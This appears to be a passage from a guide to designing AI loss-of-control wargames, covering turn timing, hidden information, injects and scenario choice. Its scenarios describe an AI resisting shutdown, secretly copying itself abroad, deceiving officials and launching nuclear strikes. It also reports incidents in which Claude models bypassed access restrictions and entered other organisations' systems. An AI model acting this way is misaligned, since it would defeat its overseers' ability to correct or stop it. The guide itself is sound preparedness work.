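Simultaneous orders also hide the AI's speed advantage. In *Intelligence Rising*, all the teams commit to their actions before they know what the others are doing, and the facilitator then resolves the actions together. This is fair to two rival governments, but an AI that runs the lab's network could read a shutdown order and respond before any engineer had carried it out.

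Designers can give the AI extra actions. In the full-day shutdown exercise, the AI could have two actions per turn while it is confined to the lab, four once it has a copy abroad and eight when it advises governments. But the control cell would then have to make 14 rulings in each late turn instead of eight. A budget of computing power, like the one players spend in The Treacherous Turn, would tie the number of actions to how many computers the AI controls.

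Conditional orders are easier to run than extra actions because each takes only one ruling. The AI player might write, "If the lab cuts the network, start the copy abroad. If it doesn't, keep the copy switched off." The AI can then react within the turn. Designers should limit both extra actions and conditional orders to things an AI can do at its own speed, such as moving files. An AI player who wants a minister to change position still has to wait for the minister to read the message.

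Designers can also shorten the turns as the AI speeds up, so that each one contains the same amount of AI progress. If research speed starts at normal and doubles every turn, the first four turns would last three months, six weeks, three weeks and 11 days. Human teams then get a chance to respond at each stage of the AI's growth. But the four turns cover only about 171 days, so a law that takes six months to pass would not be in force by the end.

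This method also stops working at very high speeds. At the research speed multipliers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, a turn containing three months' worth of progress would cover about nine hours with a superintelligent AI researcher, and 66 minutes with superintelligence in every field. Players would then be acting almost in real time, and a government could only hold a meeting in one turn.

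Fixed turns have the opposite problem, because too much can happen in each one. By late 2027 in the scenario behind *Contrary Sim*, AI systems make a year's progress every week. At that pace, a six-month round covers about 26 years of progress, and each team has two minutes to write its orders for the round.

A designer can also change the length of turns when a crisis begins. Wargame Developments (2019), a group of wargaming hobbyists, calls this technique "variable-length bounds". If two armies clearly won't meet for 12 hours, the umpire moves the game forward 12 hours instead of running 12 one-hour turns. But different players reach their important moments at different times, so a jump that suits one team may skip a decision that another team needs to make. Wargame Developments recommends keeping a standard slice of time and letting one turn use up several slices.

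In the shutdown exercise, the time slice could be a week. A strategic turn would cover 13 weeks and a crisis turn would cover one. Anything with a long schedule needs a due date, such as "new law in force in week 26", so that it isn't forgotten during the crisis or completed early. For an even faster crisis, each turn could cover about five hours, as in the National Security Institute's game.

Designers should write down the rule for slowing the clock before play starts. The triggers might include a confirmed copy of the AI outside the lab, a shutdown order or an attack that kills people. If the clock slows only for important events, players will learn to treat a slower clock as a warning, so the control cell should sometimes slow it for an event that turns out to be harmless.

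Interrupts let players respond without changing the clock for everyone. Suppose a turn covers 13 weeks and the lab's head of security would notice strange network traffic in week 3. Under ordinary rules, the AI gets another ten weeks before anyone can respond. With an interrupt, the control cell stops the turn at week 3 and gives the lab five minutes to change one order. If each of the four teams can receive one interrupt per session, interrupts add at most 20 minutes. The control cell should grant one only if somebody in that team would plausibly have noticed the event.

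Players also need time to react at the end of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe thefts of AI secrets that were revealed while the facilitator was resolving the last turn. These thefts could transform the race between the two sides, but sometimes no team responded. Adding a ten-minute reaction turn after the final rulings would show whether the players lacked time or didn't know how to respond.

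### A timetable for five hours

The 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* took almost 200 hours, an average of just over four and a half hours, so five hours is a realistic length for a strategic game. This invented timetable shortens the full-day shutdown exercise to five turns. It keeps the 12 human roles, the AI player and the eight actions per turn, and the facilitator spends two minutes on each ruling.

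| Part | Minutes each time | Times | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening briefing | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Negotiation | 14 | 5 | 70 |
| Written orders | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Rulings | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Results and news | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Break | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Debrief | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | | | **300** |

Each turn takes 42 minutes. *AGI animals wargame* describes an exercise for animal advocates that ran at a similar pace, with four rounds in three hours.

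Rulings are the bottleneck because they take 80 minutes in total, longer than negotiation, and 13 players spend most of that time waiting for one person. They are also the part most likely to overrun. If each ruling took four minutes instead of two, the exercise would run 80 minutes longer, which is more than the total time for negotiation.

A language model may not remove the bottleneck. War Room (2026) describes a student wargame in which the faculty used one to help with rulings. A faculty member briefed the students on the main results immediately, but the detailed report took another 30 to 60 minutes. In a 42-minute turn, a report that slow might arrive after the players had written their next orders.

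Splitting the results this way is still a good idea. The facilitator can announce the main outcomes in two minutes and let the teams start negotiating while an assistant writes up the details. A second adjudicator could also rule on the AI's two actions during the negotiation, which would save four minutes per turn, or 20 over the session. The AI player would then have to submit orders before the humans, so conditional orders would become more important.

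*Contrary Sim* goes further and has the language model make all the rulings, processing up to 15 actions at once. A person who spent two minutes on each would need half an hour. But teams get only four minutes per round to talk to each other, and an organiser who saves time on rulings should probably use some of it to lengthen these talks. The game's visible countdown is easier to copy than its automated rulings. It turns red for the last 15 seconds, but the game master starts the next phase by hand and can let a promising conversation finish.

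Any overrun tends to shorten the debrief, because it comes last, so the organiser should stop play after four hours and ten minutes even if a turn is unfinished. If the rulings take too long in a trial run, it is better to drop a whole turn, which frees 42 minutes, than to shorten every negotiation.

### Choosing the starting date

The starting date determines which problems the players can still prevent. "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence. With three-month turns, China would have had three turns to persuade the United States to accept a pause. If a treaty took two turns to negotiate and a third to put into effect, China would have had to propose it immediately. New chip factories would not have helped because they take years to build. China's defeat is therefore weak evidence about what a cautious Chinese government could achieve if it started earlier.

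RAND sets its exercises only 12 to 18 months ahead because, as Smith and colleagues explain, AI is improving so quickly that they wanted to see what a crisis could look like in the short term. A near date also lets officials use what they already know, but the scenarios go out of date quickly. The one they ran in spring 2025 starts in late 2025 or early 2026, which has already passed. Anyone reusing it will need to change more than the date, because the participants' knowledge of AI and of their own government will have changed.

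A game set far in the future has a different problem, because somebody has to invent the politics. Avin and colleagues started their early games between 2020 and 2028 and made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly because they didn't think they could run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later found that this pace was surprisingly close to what happened, but designers can't count on a sped-up timeline being that accurate.

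The calendar year matters much less. The Montréal version of the AI Futures Project's exercise begins in January 2028 instead of April 2027, but at about the same point in AI progress. The later date therefore changes little unless something else, such as an election, happens in between.

Starting earlier takes more playing time. At half an hour per three-month turn, the last nine months before superintelligence take an hour and a half to play, and the last two years take four hours. The organiser can save time by beginning with one long turn. In a new version of "Optimal China", the first turn could cover 15 months, during which each government chooses one major project, such as a treaty or a chip factory. The remaining nine months would then proceed as before, and the organiser could see whether the extra time had helped China.

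## Handling secret information

Extra time to react helps players only if they know something has happened. In a real loss of control, the lab might be wrong about its model's goals, a government might not know that a rival has stolen a copy, and the public might have heard nothing. A closed game, in which players know only what their characters would, can reproduce this confusion. But the control cell then has much more to track, and some players may miss the most important event of the day.

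### What to hide and from whom

A fact is worth hiding from a team if knowing it would change what the team does and the team has some chance of discovering it. If nobody can discover the fact, players can't tell its effects from bad luck.

| Hidden fact | Who knows at first | How others might find out |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals | Control cell and usually the AI player | Tests, or something the AI does |
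| The AI's true abilities | Control cell and AI player | The model succeeds at a task it had failed in tests |
| Secret research | The team doing it | Spying, or a researcher who changes jobs |
| A theft | The thief | An alarm, or a rival's sudden progress |
| A private deal | The teams that made it | One of them talks |
| A copy outside the lab | Control cell and AI player | An unexplained payment to a cloud company |

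The game designer who played the Berkeley test of *The Endgame* thinks the AI's abilities should probably stay private, since a dangerous AI is likely to take people by surprise. The lab still needs some information about its model, so the control cell can give the lab a card listing what the model has done in tests, and give the AI player another card listing what the model can actually do.

The control cell has to track what three human teams, the AI player and the public have heard about each secret, so six secrets mean 30 entries to check every turn. Two or three are probably enough for a first session. In the shutdown exercise, the most important secrets are the AI's goals and its copy abroad, because either could make the President's order fail.

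### Whether the AI player knows the AI's goals

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, Adler played the AI and rolled the dice for its values, and so knew them from the start. Knowing the values early lets the player make plans that last several turns, such as being helpful now to gain access later. But the other players can watch that person's face, and someone who has just rolled a power-seeking AI may not be able to sound relaxed when the President asks whether the model is safe.

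Alternatively, only the control cell knows the secret. The AI player gets an honest-looking brief about serving hospitals and banks, and states aims as usual. The control cell then decides what the AI really did. For example, if the player writes "free up space on the hospital's servers", the control cell might rule that the AI deleted the backups and didn't report it. The player can sincerely deny any bad intentions because they don't know of any.

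This works well for an AI that cuts corners, since that doesn't take a long-term plan. If the AI is secretly resisting a shutdown, it works badly because the control cell would have to plan the scheming while also running the game. The AI player may also get annoyed at being blamed for things they didn't choose to do.

For an exercise about hidden resistance, it is better to tell the AI player the secret and keep them out of the other players' sight. The player can sit in a separate room and answer questions in writing, which is how most people talk to an AI. Typing is slower than speaking, but it leaves a record of everything the AI told each team.

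### Moving secrets around the room

Existing exercises separate public and private information in similar ways. In the games that Avin and colleagues describe, negotiation alternates with phases for private and public actions, and the facilitator reports results to one team or to everyone. Contrary Research gives each team private feedback on its own device. The shared screen never shows how well any team is doing, so teams can bluff about it.

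*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the players' slides for *Intelligence Rising*, has each team plan in its own headquarters and requires at least one of its two actions per round to be public. This rule would be useful in the shutdown exercise, where it would limit the three human teams to one secret action each per turn and give every team public actions to interpret. The AI should be exempt, because an AI in hiding would be unlikely to make half its actions public.

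A turn of the five-hour shutdown exercise could then work like this:

1. Players negotiate in the shared room or in their team's own room. Before the first turn, each player has also read a sealed page of private information, which may differ from their teammates' pages.
2. Each team writes its two orders on identical forms and marks each one public or private. It adds one sentence about what it thinks is going on.
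3. The team puts each form in a tray marked "networked" or "offline". An assistant copies the networked forms for the AI player, because the model can read anything on the lab's network.
4. The AI player writes the AI's orders while the facilitator rules on the human teams' actions.
5. The facilitator announces the public results, and the assistant hands every team an envelope with its private ones.

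Every team must get an envelope every turn, even if the note inside reads "nothing to report". Otherwise, players will notice who received one and start asking why.

### One ledger for the whole game

The control cell should keep a single ledger of hidden facts, recording what is true and what each team believes about each one. A team's beliefs may differ from what the control cell has told it, so teams describe their beliefs in a sentence on the order form.

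Suppose that in turn 2 the rival government's intelligence chief orders the theft of the lab's model, and the attempt succeeds. The lab has an alarm that sounds in 70 per cent of turns with a theft and 20 per cent of turns without one. It sounds. If the head of security had put the chance of a theft that turn at 30 per cent, the alarm should raise it to 60. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | After turn 2 | After turn 3 | After turn 4 |
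|---|---|---|---|
| True state | The rival has a working copy | The rival's lab uses the copy for research | The original is off and the copy is running |
| Rival government | The leader and intelligence chief know | The head of its leading lab also knows | The same three know |
| Lab | Thinks a theft is 60 per cent likely | Finds a gap in its network records and tells nobody | Thinks the shutdown worked |
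| Government | Thinks the model is secure | Hears that the rival is progressing quickly | Orders the shutdown, then suspects a theft |
| AI player | Saw the copy leave and kept quiet | Has no contact with the copy | Now plays only the copy |
| Public | Has heard nothing | Has heard nothing | Knows about the shutdown but not the theft |

The control cell has to roll for the alarm every turn, even when nobody attempts a theft. If the alarm sounded only after real thefts, the lab could treat it as proof of theft. With these odds, there is a 67 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in five turns without a theft, so the head of security has good reason to hesitate before telling the President.

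The ledger is most useful in turn 4. Without it, a tired facilitator could easily announce that the model is offline everywhere, and then have to retract that when the rival used its copy. The ledger also records findings missing from the public story. The lab had a warning two turns before the government suspected anything, and the rival's technology minister, who could shut down the data centre holding the copy, is the only member of that team who doesn't know the copy exists.

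### Red Horizon's accidental AI crisis

Red Horizon, a crisis exercise at Harvard, shows how realistic secrecy can be and how much effort it can take. The exercise divides up to 70 participants, many of them senior officials or military officers, into American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams with confidential briefings. It isn't about losing control of an AI system. The 2018 scenario was the collapse of the North Korean regime, according to Russia Matters' announcement, *Red Horizon*.

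*Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center, which runs the exercise, describes what happened to the American team that year. A software crash caused the AI in the combat software to take over the American side, with the goal of winning. It began preparing a nuclear first strike on Russia and China. When the screens came back, they showed the paths of the missiles, every American submarine on the surface and a countdown from 50 seconds. A staff member who operated the team's systems had to cancel the launches one by one and finished with about five seconds left.

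The other three teams carried on negotiating and learned of the incident only at the final debrief. The essay calls it "Skynet", after the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. One American player called the incident terrifying, and said the team hadn't come to the exercise thinking it was possible. That kind of surprise is very hard to produce on purpose. It is also realistic for a government to keep quiet about a launch it has just stopped.

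But if the four teams were about the same size, roughly three-quarters of the players missed the event from which the American team learned the most about AI. They could hear about it afterwards but didn't have to make any decisions about it.

The secret may also have been less realistic than it looked. Arvid Bell, the exercise's director, explains in Harvard International Review's *On Post-Soviet Conflict and Simulating Negotiations* that teams can track each other's forces in real time, so either the fault appeared only on American screens or nobody else was watching. In reality, Moscow and Beijing would probably have noticed a submarine fleet surfacing, and the negotiations would have changed completely.

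Red Horizon may have had nobody deciding what Russia and China could see. According to the Davis Center, the exercise deliberately has no control cell, a term its designers use for staff who check players' moves and reject unrealistic ones. They think too much checking makes an exercise sterile and discourages players from innovating. Players can act at any moment and discover secrets for themselves, as when Russian intelligence hacked American emails. The lack of central control has a drawback, though. One participant in 2019 felt that the main issues "got lost in the weeds" because so much was happening elsewhere.

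A designer can keep the freedom and still have someone track the hidden facts. It also helps to set a turn by which every important secret must affect every team. After the American launch, for example, the Russian team could have received an unexplained report of a surfaced submarine. The incident would have stayed secret, but the Russians would have had to decide how to respond.

### How secrets get out

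A facilitator can reveal a secret by asking "Are you sure?" when a team is about to make a mistake, or by pausing to check the ledger only when there is something to hide. One solution is to keep the AI's goals from the facilitator who talks to players, much as doctors in some medical trials don't know which patients received the real drug. A separate ledger keeper then gives the facilitator the odds or the result for any action that depends on a hidden fact. If nobody is available to keep the ledger separately, the facilitator can at least ask every team the same questions and check the ledger before every ruling.

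Assistants can also contradict each other about hidden facts. One might tell the rival that its stolen copy works perfectly, while another tells the lab that the thieves got only half the file. To prevent this, the ledger keeper should approve every statement about a hidden fact. If a contradiction still gets through, the control cell can blame an unreliable source, provided the information came from one. If it didn't, the control cell should admit the mistake so that players don't look for a plot behind it.

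Players will also suspect that technical faults are deliberate. One participant in Red Horizon's 2019 session found the communication problems so realistic that they wondered whether these were part of the scenario. In an AI exercise, a lost message looks the same as sabotage by the AI. The organiser should agree with the players on a phrase, such as "real problem", that staff will use only for genuine faults.

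Many of these mistakes happen because exercises have too few staff. If each of the 13 players in the shutdown exercise sent two messages per turn through the control cell, and each message took a minute to log and deliver, one person would spend 26 minutes of a 42-minute turn on them. Red Horizon hired about 30 specialists to run its technical systems and immersive environment, roughly one for every two or three players. At that ratio the shutdown exercise would have five or six, but it can probably manage with a facilitator, a ledger keeper and an assistant if players carry their own messages and only orders go through the control cell.

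### When players already suspect the AI

Participants can guess some secrets from the invitation. An official who has agreed to join a loss-of-control exercise will suspect the AI as soon as the power fails in the scenario, so being the first to blame it takes no particular skill.

Players who know the theme of an exercise may still be unsure who the culprit is. RAND openly calls its series Day After AGI, but when the participants described by Smith and colleagues didn't know who was behind the attack, they considered China and terrorists as well as a rogue AI. The published report now identifies the culprit, so anyone who reuses the scenario should consider changing it to a different one. Players can also warn each other, so if several groups are going to play the same scenario, the organiser should ask each one to keep quiet until the last has finished.

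A vaguer invitation would help keep the AI's role a surprise. The AI surprised Red Horizon's players partly because they expected a crisis in Korea. But officials who agree to discuss one subject and end up discussing another may not come back, and an invitation that doesn't mention AI may not attract the people who know most about it. The organiser could describe the exercise as "a national security crisis in which technology plays a part", which is honest and reveals little.

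Decoy crises are incidents that look as though the AI caused them but have an ordinary explanation. In the shutdown exercise, a contractor's mistake could delete a hospital's records, a faulty update could close a bank, and a storm could cut off a data centre. If the AI causes a fourth incident, a team that blames it for all four will be wrong three times. The decoys have to do real damage in the game, or players will learn to ignore them. Discussing three decoys for ten minutes each would use 30 of the 70 minutes available for negotiation, so it is best to choose ones that affect the main decision, such as the hospital's lost records, which would make a shutdown look more dangerous.

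Decoys can't help much if players know that the AI is always hostile, so it needs to be harmless in some sessions. In those sessions, a team that cuts off the AI has to explain the damage this does to the team's hospitals.

Players' private estimates of the AI's goals, collected before the first turn, also show how much they already suspected. If the median player thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the AI would secretly resist, and it does, the exercise provides very little evidence that officials would notice a real case. Spotting the resistance is much more impressive if the median was 20 per cent.

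### Playing with everything in the open

A designer can avoid nearly all of these problems by having no secrets. RAND's format comes close, because all the participants hear the same briefings. In a fully open exercise, everyone would also know the AI's goals and abilities from the start, and the ledger would be posted on the wall.

Sharing the secret information with all players is often better for newcomers, who may not be able to tell a clue from a harmless detail. They can watch an AI agree to a shutdown while it keeps a copy running elsewhere, and understand why. One facilitator can also run the session without envelopes or a ledger keeper.

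An open exercise is also a demanding test of a response plan. If the plan fails even when officials know the AI's goals and where its copies are, better detection alone won't fix it. They may need the legal power to shut down a data centre, or an agreement with the country where it stands. In a closed exercise, they could blame the same failure on missing information and leave the plan unchanged.

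An open exercise can't show whether anyone would have noticed the problem. Players also find it hard to ignore what they know. A player who has read the AI's goals on the wall is unlikely to trust its advice, even if the President they are playing would.

The five-hour exercise has time for both. The organiser can run four turns with secrets, then show everyone the ledger and use the fifth turn to replay the fourth. If the President makes the same decision with all the facts, secrecy probably wasn't the reason for it. If the decision changes, players can try to identify which fact changed it and who already knew that fact. In the theft case, if the lab's head of security had passed on the alarm, the President might have called the rival's leader before ordering the shutdown.

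## Writing the opening scenario and the injected events

Players can only consider the facts they are given. Most of these come from the opening scenario and many of the rest from injects, so whoever writes them largely decides which problems players notice first. RAND's Robot Insurgency, the scenario used in the four runs in 2025, shows how much can depend on one missing fact.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

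In the first briefing, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. An intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss who might have done it, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

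The second briefing is set a week later. Investigators have established that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started acting on their own, for instance by taking over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown. Participants reconsider their first-turn recommendations and decide what to recommend now.

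Smith and colleagues found that the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible. Participants said an attack by China would be an act of war and would require a forceful response that also prevented Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. An attack by terrorists might require a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI were responsible, the United States would need China's help almost immediately to stop it from spreading.

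If the first briefing had blamed a rogue AI, participants would probably have started by discussing cooperation, and this conflict might never have come up. Withholding the attacker's identity also led them to look for "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever is responsible, so a government can prepare them in advance. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating possibly compromised data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

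Participants said their uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. An organiser who wants to compare how cautious groups are should therefore give them all the same estimate of the danger, because otherwise each group will imagine its own.

The agents' motives stay hidden until the end. Participants wanted to understand the agents' psychology better, but the briefings gave them no way to do so. If a designer wants players to discuss negotiating with a rogue AI, a single ambiguous message from it would give them something to interpret.

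### What a fixed second turn costs

RAND's second briefing stays the same whatever participants recommend, so the exercise can produce a list of no-regret measures but can't show whether any of them would work.

The culprit is also fixed. A group that blamed China learns that it was wrong, but no group has to cope with having shared its defence plans with a country that turns out to be the attacker, a mistake that could be just as dangerous.

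Writing a separate briefing for every decision quickly becomes impractical. If players can choose between four responses in each turn, the designer needs four second briefings and 16 third ones. It is much easier to write one briefing with two versions of a few sentences. For example, one sentence could depend on whether the group isolated the data centres, another on whether it warned other countries, and a third on whether it moved forces towards China. These six sentences can be combined into eight different briefings, and the facilitator can pick the right versions during a five-minute break.

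For future runs, RAND is instead considering letting participants identify the attacker quickly, or starting with the country's infrastructure better protected. A fixed plot suits this test because every group faces the same attack and only the preparations differ. But an organiser who wants to judge decisions made during the crisis needs a plot that can change.

### Choosing which crisis to write

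Designers who write several scenarios can easily repeat the same type of threat. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 planning scenarios. Twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of government capabilities towards that threat.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, because experts disagree too much about AI for anyone to rank the dangers reliably. Their loss-of-control scenarios vary in whether AI is concentrated in a few hands or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been building better versions of itself (recursive self-improvement), which gives eight combinations. When several scenarios fit the same combination, they choose the most severe.

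The examples below are invented, except for RAND's scenario in row 5 and the shutdown exercise in row 1.

| Row | Access to the AI | Harm | Self-improvement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concentrated | Tangible | No | A lab's model may resist a shutdown, and hospitals depend on it |
| 2 | Concentrated | Tangible | Yes | A lab's self-improving AI diverts electricity from a city to its own data centre |
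| 3 | Concentrated | Intangible | No | The model that drafts ministers' briefings has been slanting them for months |
| 4 | Concentrated | Intangible | Yes | A lab can no longer check the systems its AI is building |
| 5 | Widely spread | Tangible | No | Robot Insurgency |
| 6 | Widely spread | Tangible | Yes | Copies in many countries improve one another and disrupt factories |
| 7 | Widely spread | Intangible | No | Thousands of companies' trading agents interact too quickly for anyone to correct them |
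| 8 | Widely spread | Intangible | Yes | Self-improving models gradually take over decisions in banks and ministries |

Few organisers can run all eight scenarios. Rows 2, 3, 5 and 8 make a good set of four because each value of each axis appears twice and any two rows differ on exactly two axes. An organiser with time for only two scenarios can use rows 4 and 5, which differ on all three axes. A measure that helps in both is promising, but if it helps in only one, the organiser won't know which difference mattered.

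In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that the capabilities governments needed varied about as much between scenarios of the same type as between scenarios of different types, such as loss of control and cyberattacks. This suggests that one loss-of-control scenario can't represent all the others. The evidence is weak because the team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list. The team also acknowledges that other researchers would choose different scenarios.

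The three axes leave out whether the AI is deliberately resisting people. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers this crucial because it changes the response. In an accident like row 7, automatic circuit breakers could stop the problem by cutting the connections between systems, much as a stock exchange halts trading. An AI working against its operators can adapt, so a government needs a planned series of increasingly drastic measures. If all eight scenarios involve a scheming AI, players won't practise handling an accident.

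The designer also has to decide how far the crisis has progressed when play begins. Many of RAND's participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had already spread so widely. This was acceptable for RAND, which wanted to know what the government should build beforehand. In some runs, RAND also asked participants to suggest what could have prevented the crisis. But a government that wants to rehearse a response should start the scenario earlier, when a response can still affect the outcome.

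Mengesha and colleagues' method for rating capabilities can also help with this choice. They divide a scenario into points in time and ask at each one whether anyone needs the capability yet, whether a well-meaning government would know that it should act and agree to do so, and whether the action could still reach its target.

Play in the shutdown exercise should begin when the lab reports its suspicions, because the answer to all three questions is then yes. An order is needed a day earlier, when the model first tries to copy itself, but nobody has noticed yet. Starting once a copy is running abroad would be too late, since a domestic order can't reach it.

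### Writing an inject

WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* describes an AI exercise document from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in which each of three modules has injects, discussion questions and desired discussion outcomes. Writing down the desired outcomes is useful because it shows which injects would only add atmosphere. For each inject in a wargame, the author should also specify what decision it forces, who receives it, how reliable it is, when it arrives and what would cancel it.

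An inject should give the player a specific decision to make and a deadline that stops them from putting it off. "The lab asks for soldiers to protect its data centre from protesters tonight" does both, while "Protesters gather outside the lab" gives the President nothing in particular to decide. The inject shouldn't recommend an answer, because most players will agree to a request if they're told that experts consider it essential.

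An injected event should go to someone who would plausibly hear the news first and can choose whether to share it. For example, a network fault could go to the lab's head of security, who may prefer to investigate before telling the chief executive. The format should match the recipient. In a half-day simulation at Georgia Tech, participants received many invented press releases and intelligence reports. Receiving so many documents is realistic, but reading them takes time. At 240 words a minute, five 300-word documents take over six minutes to read, and teams in the five-hour shutdown exercise have only 14 minutes per turn to negotiate.

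The reliability of information matters most when players have to decide whether there is a crisis at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise held in Washington on 8 April 2025 that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab. Players then encountered signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed AGI. They represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government.

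RAND's participants knew from the start that an attack had killed people, but players in the institute's exercise had to judge whether the evidence justified a response. Disagreement over that judgment could delay a real government for days. One participant said afterwards that no plan existed for any of these events and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. However, the workshop included so many developments that it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from the ambiguity and how much from the number of problems.

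For each ambiguous report, the control cell should record whether it is true and where it came from. Suppose two sources say that a model has escaped. The second report adds little if both sources heard the story from the same engineer, and players who ask about this can get an answer only if the control cell knows it.

An inject also needs a rule for when to cancel it, because players may do something that makes it absurd. In the Georgia Tech simulation, a preliminary report from the World Health Organization described a disease outbreak in Central Asia that AI had helped to cause. The player representing China closed the borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, causing confusion and economic instability around the world. The simulation's director said no one could have predicted this. If the next inject had infected travellers arriving in Beijing, the control cell would have had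 to drop it or explain how the travellers got in.

### Scheduled, triggered and random events

Scheduled events, such as RAND's second briefing or an announced capability jump, are the easiest to run and work well for comparing groups, but they don't reflect what players have done.

A triggered event happens because of a player's action. For instance, if the lab cuts the model off from the internet, a hospital reports that it can't access patient records. Triggered events make players' decisions feel consequential, but the author may prepare some that nobody sees. If a story depends on three triggers in a row and each has a 60 per cent chance of happening, about 22 per cent of sessions will reach the end. The author can solve this by setting a deadline for each important event. The event happens early if players trigger it and on the deadline if they don't, unless they have done something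 that cancels it.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, publishes HAIWIRE, a card exercise about AI incidents. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) explains that participants draw a random incident and then a series of random injects, and respond to each one. In the paper's example, a company's chess-playing robot has broken a seven-year-old opponent's finger. In the first inject, employees are furious because the company has told them so little.

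That inject would work after almost any incident, as it must when nobody knows which one it will follow. It tests whether a company communicates well in a crisis. But a card this general can't give players evidence about a particular AI, such as a test result that contradicts an earlier one. A loss-of-control exercise should therefore use random draws mainly for decoys and for background events, such as a storm or a bank failure.

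Random draws also make groups harder to compare. If two groups each draw four cards from a deck of 12, they will share only 1.3 cards on average. The organiser can instead shuffle the deck once and use the same order for every group, so that all players face the same events but still don't know what is coming.

A language model can also write injects during play. Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe, software in which a language model can prepare, play or moderate a wargame. They found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to the moderator's instructions was enough to produce plausible outside events. When the model's rulings went wrong, it usually repeated earlier output or invented plans the players never made. Someone should therefore check each new inject against the players' orders and the ledger of hidden facts.

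### Turning real incidents into a chain of injects

Designers can base some of their misbehaving AIs on real cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude did things it shouldn't have on real websites, such as submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

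Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives more detail about one of them. On 18 July, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a case. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

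The police didn't learn of this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than two months later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Prokerala also reports that the White House responded to Anthropic's report by directing AI companies to secure their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

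The delay is more useful to a designer than the tip itself. A government that learns 81 days late about a message in a spam folder may wonder what other information hasn't reached it, even if the message alone isn't a crisis.

An earlier case suggests a way to make that worry worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July after scanning about 141,000 records of its models' activity. That scan missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

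The invented chain below adapts these events for the shutdown exercise, in which each turn is a week. The false tip is now about fraud, because players who recognised the Philadelphia case would know it did little harm.

| | Inject 1: the false tip | Inject 2: the newspaper | Inject 3: the missed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Eleven weeks ago, during a test, the model sent a government website a false tip accusing a hospital supplier of fraud. Nobody outside the lab knows. | A newspaper has found out about the tip and asks why the lab kept quiet. | The lab's first review missed some records. They show that the model entered the supplier's computers in an earlier test, after the lab had told it that the test was a simulation. |
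| Decision | Whom should the lab tell, and should it cut off web access during tests? | Should the President restrict the model or support the lab? | Should the President order a shutdown, although hospitals rely on the model? |
| Recipient | The lab's head of security | Everyone | The embedded evaluator |
| Reliability | True | True about the tip, but wrong in saying that the supplier lost a contract | The records prove that the model got in. They don't show whether it left a copy behind. |
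| Timing | Start of turn 1 | Start of turn 3 | Start of turn 4 |
| Cancelled if | Never | The lab has already made the tip public | The lab has already used an action to search all its records |

If the lab publishes the story itself, it avoids the newspaper's mistake and the accusation of a cover-up. The President still has to decide how to respond, but has more reason to trust the lab. Without the cancellation rule, honest players would face the same scandal as secretive ones.

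If the lab searches all its records before turn 4, the head of security privately receives the finding from the third inject and must decide whether to share it. The control cell should also tell the lab that the search found nothing else as serious, because if a thorough search can't reassure players, they will learn that looking for problems only creates more of them.

The third inject should leave room for disagreement. The model broke into a real company's computers, but it had been told that the target was simulated, so the records alone don't show that it was trying to escape. The evaluator might conclude that the system is dangerous, while the lab's head of research concludes that the test was badly configured. The control cell should decide before play whether the supplier's computers hold a copy of the model, so that an inspection can find it if it is there.

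## Setting goals, victory conditions and scores

The head of research and the evaluator each respond to the same records partly according to their own goals. If the game keeps score, most players will try to raise theirs, so assigning points influences many of their decisions.

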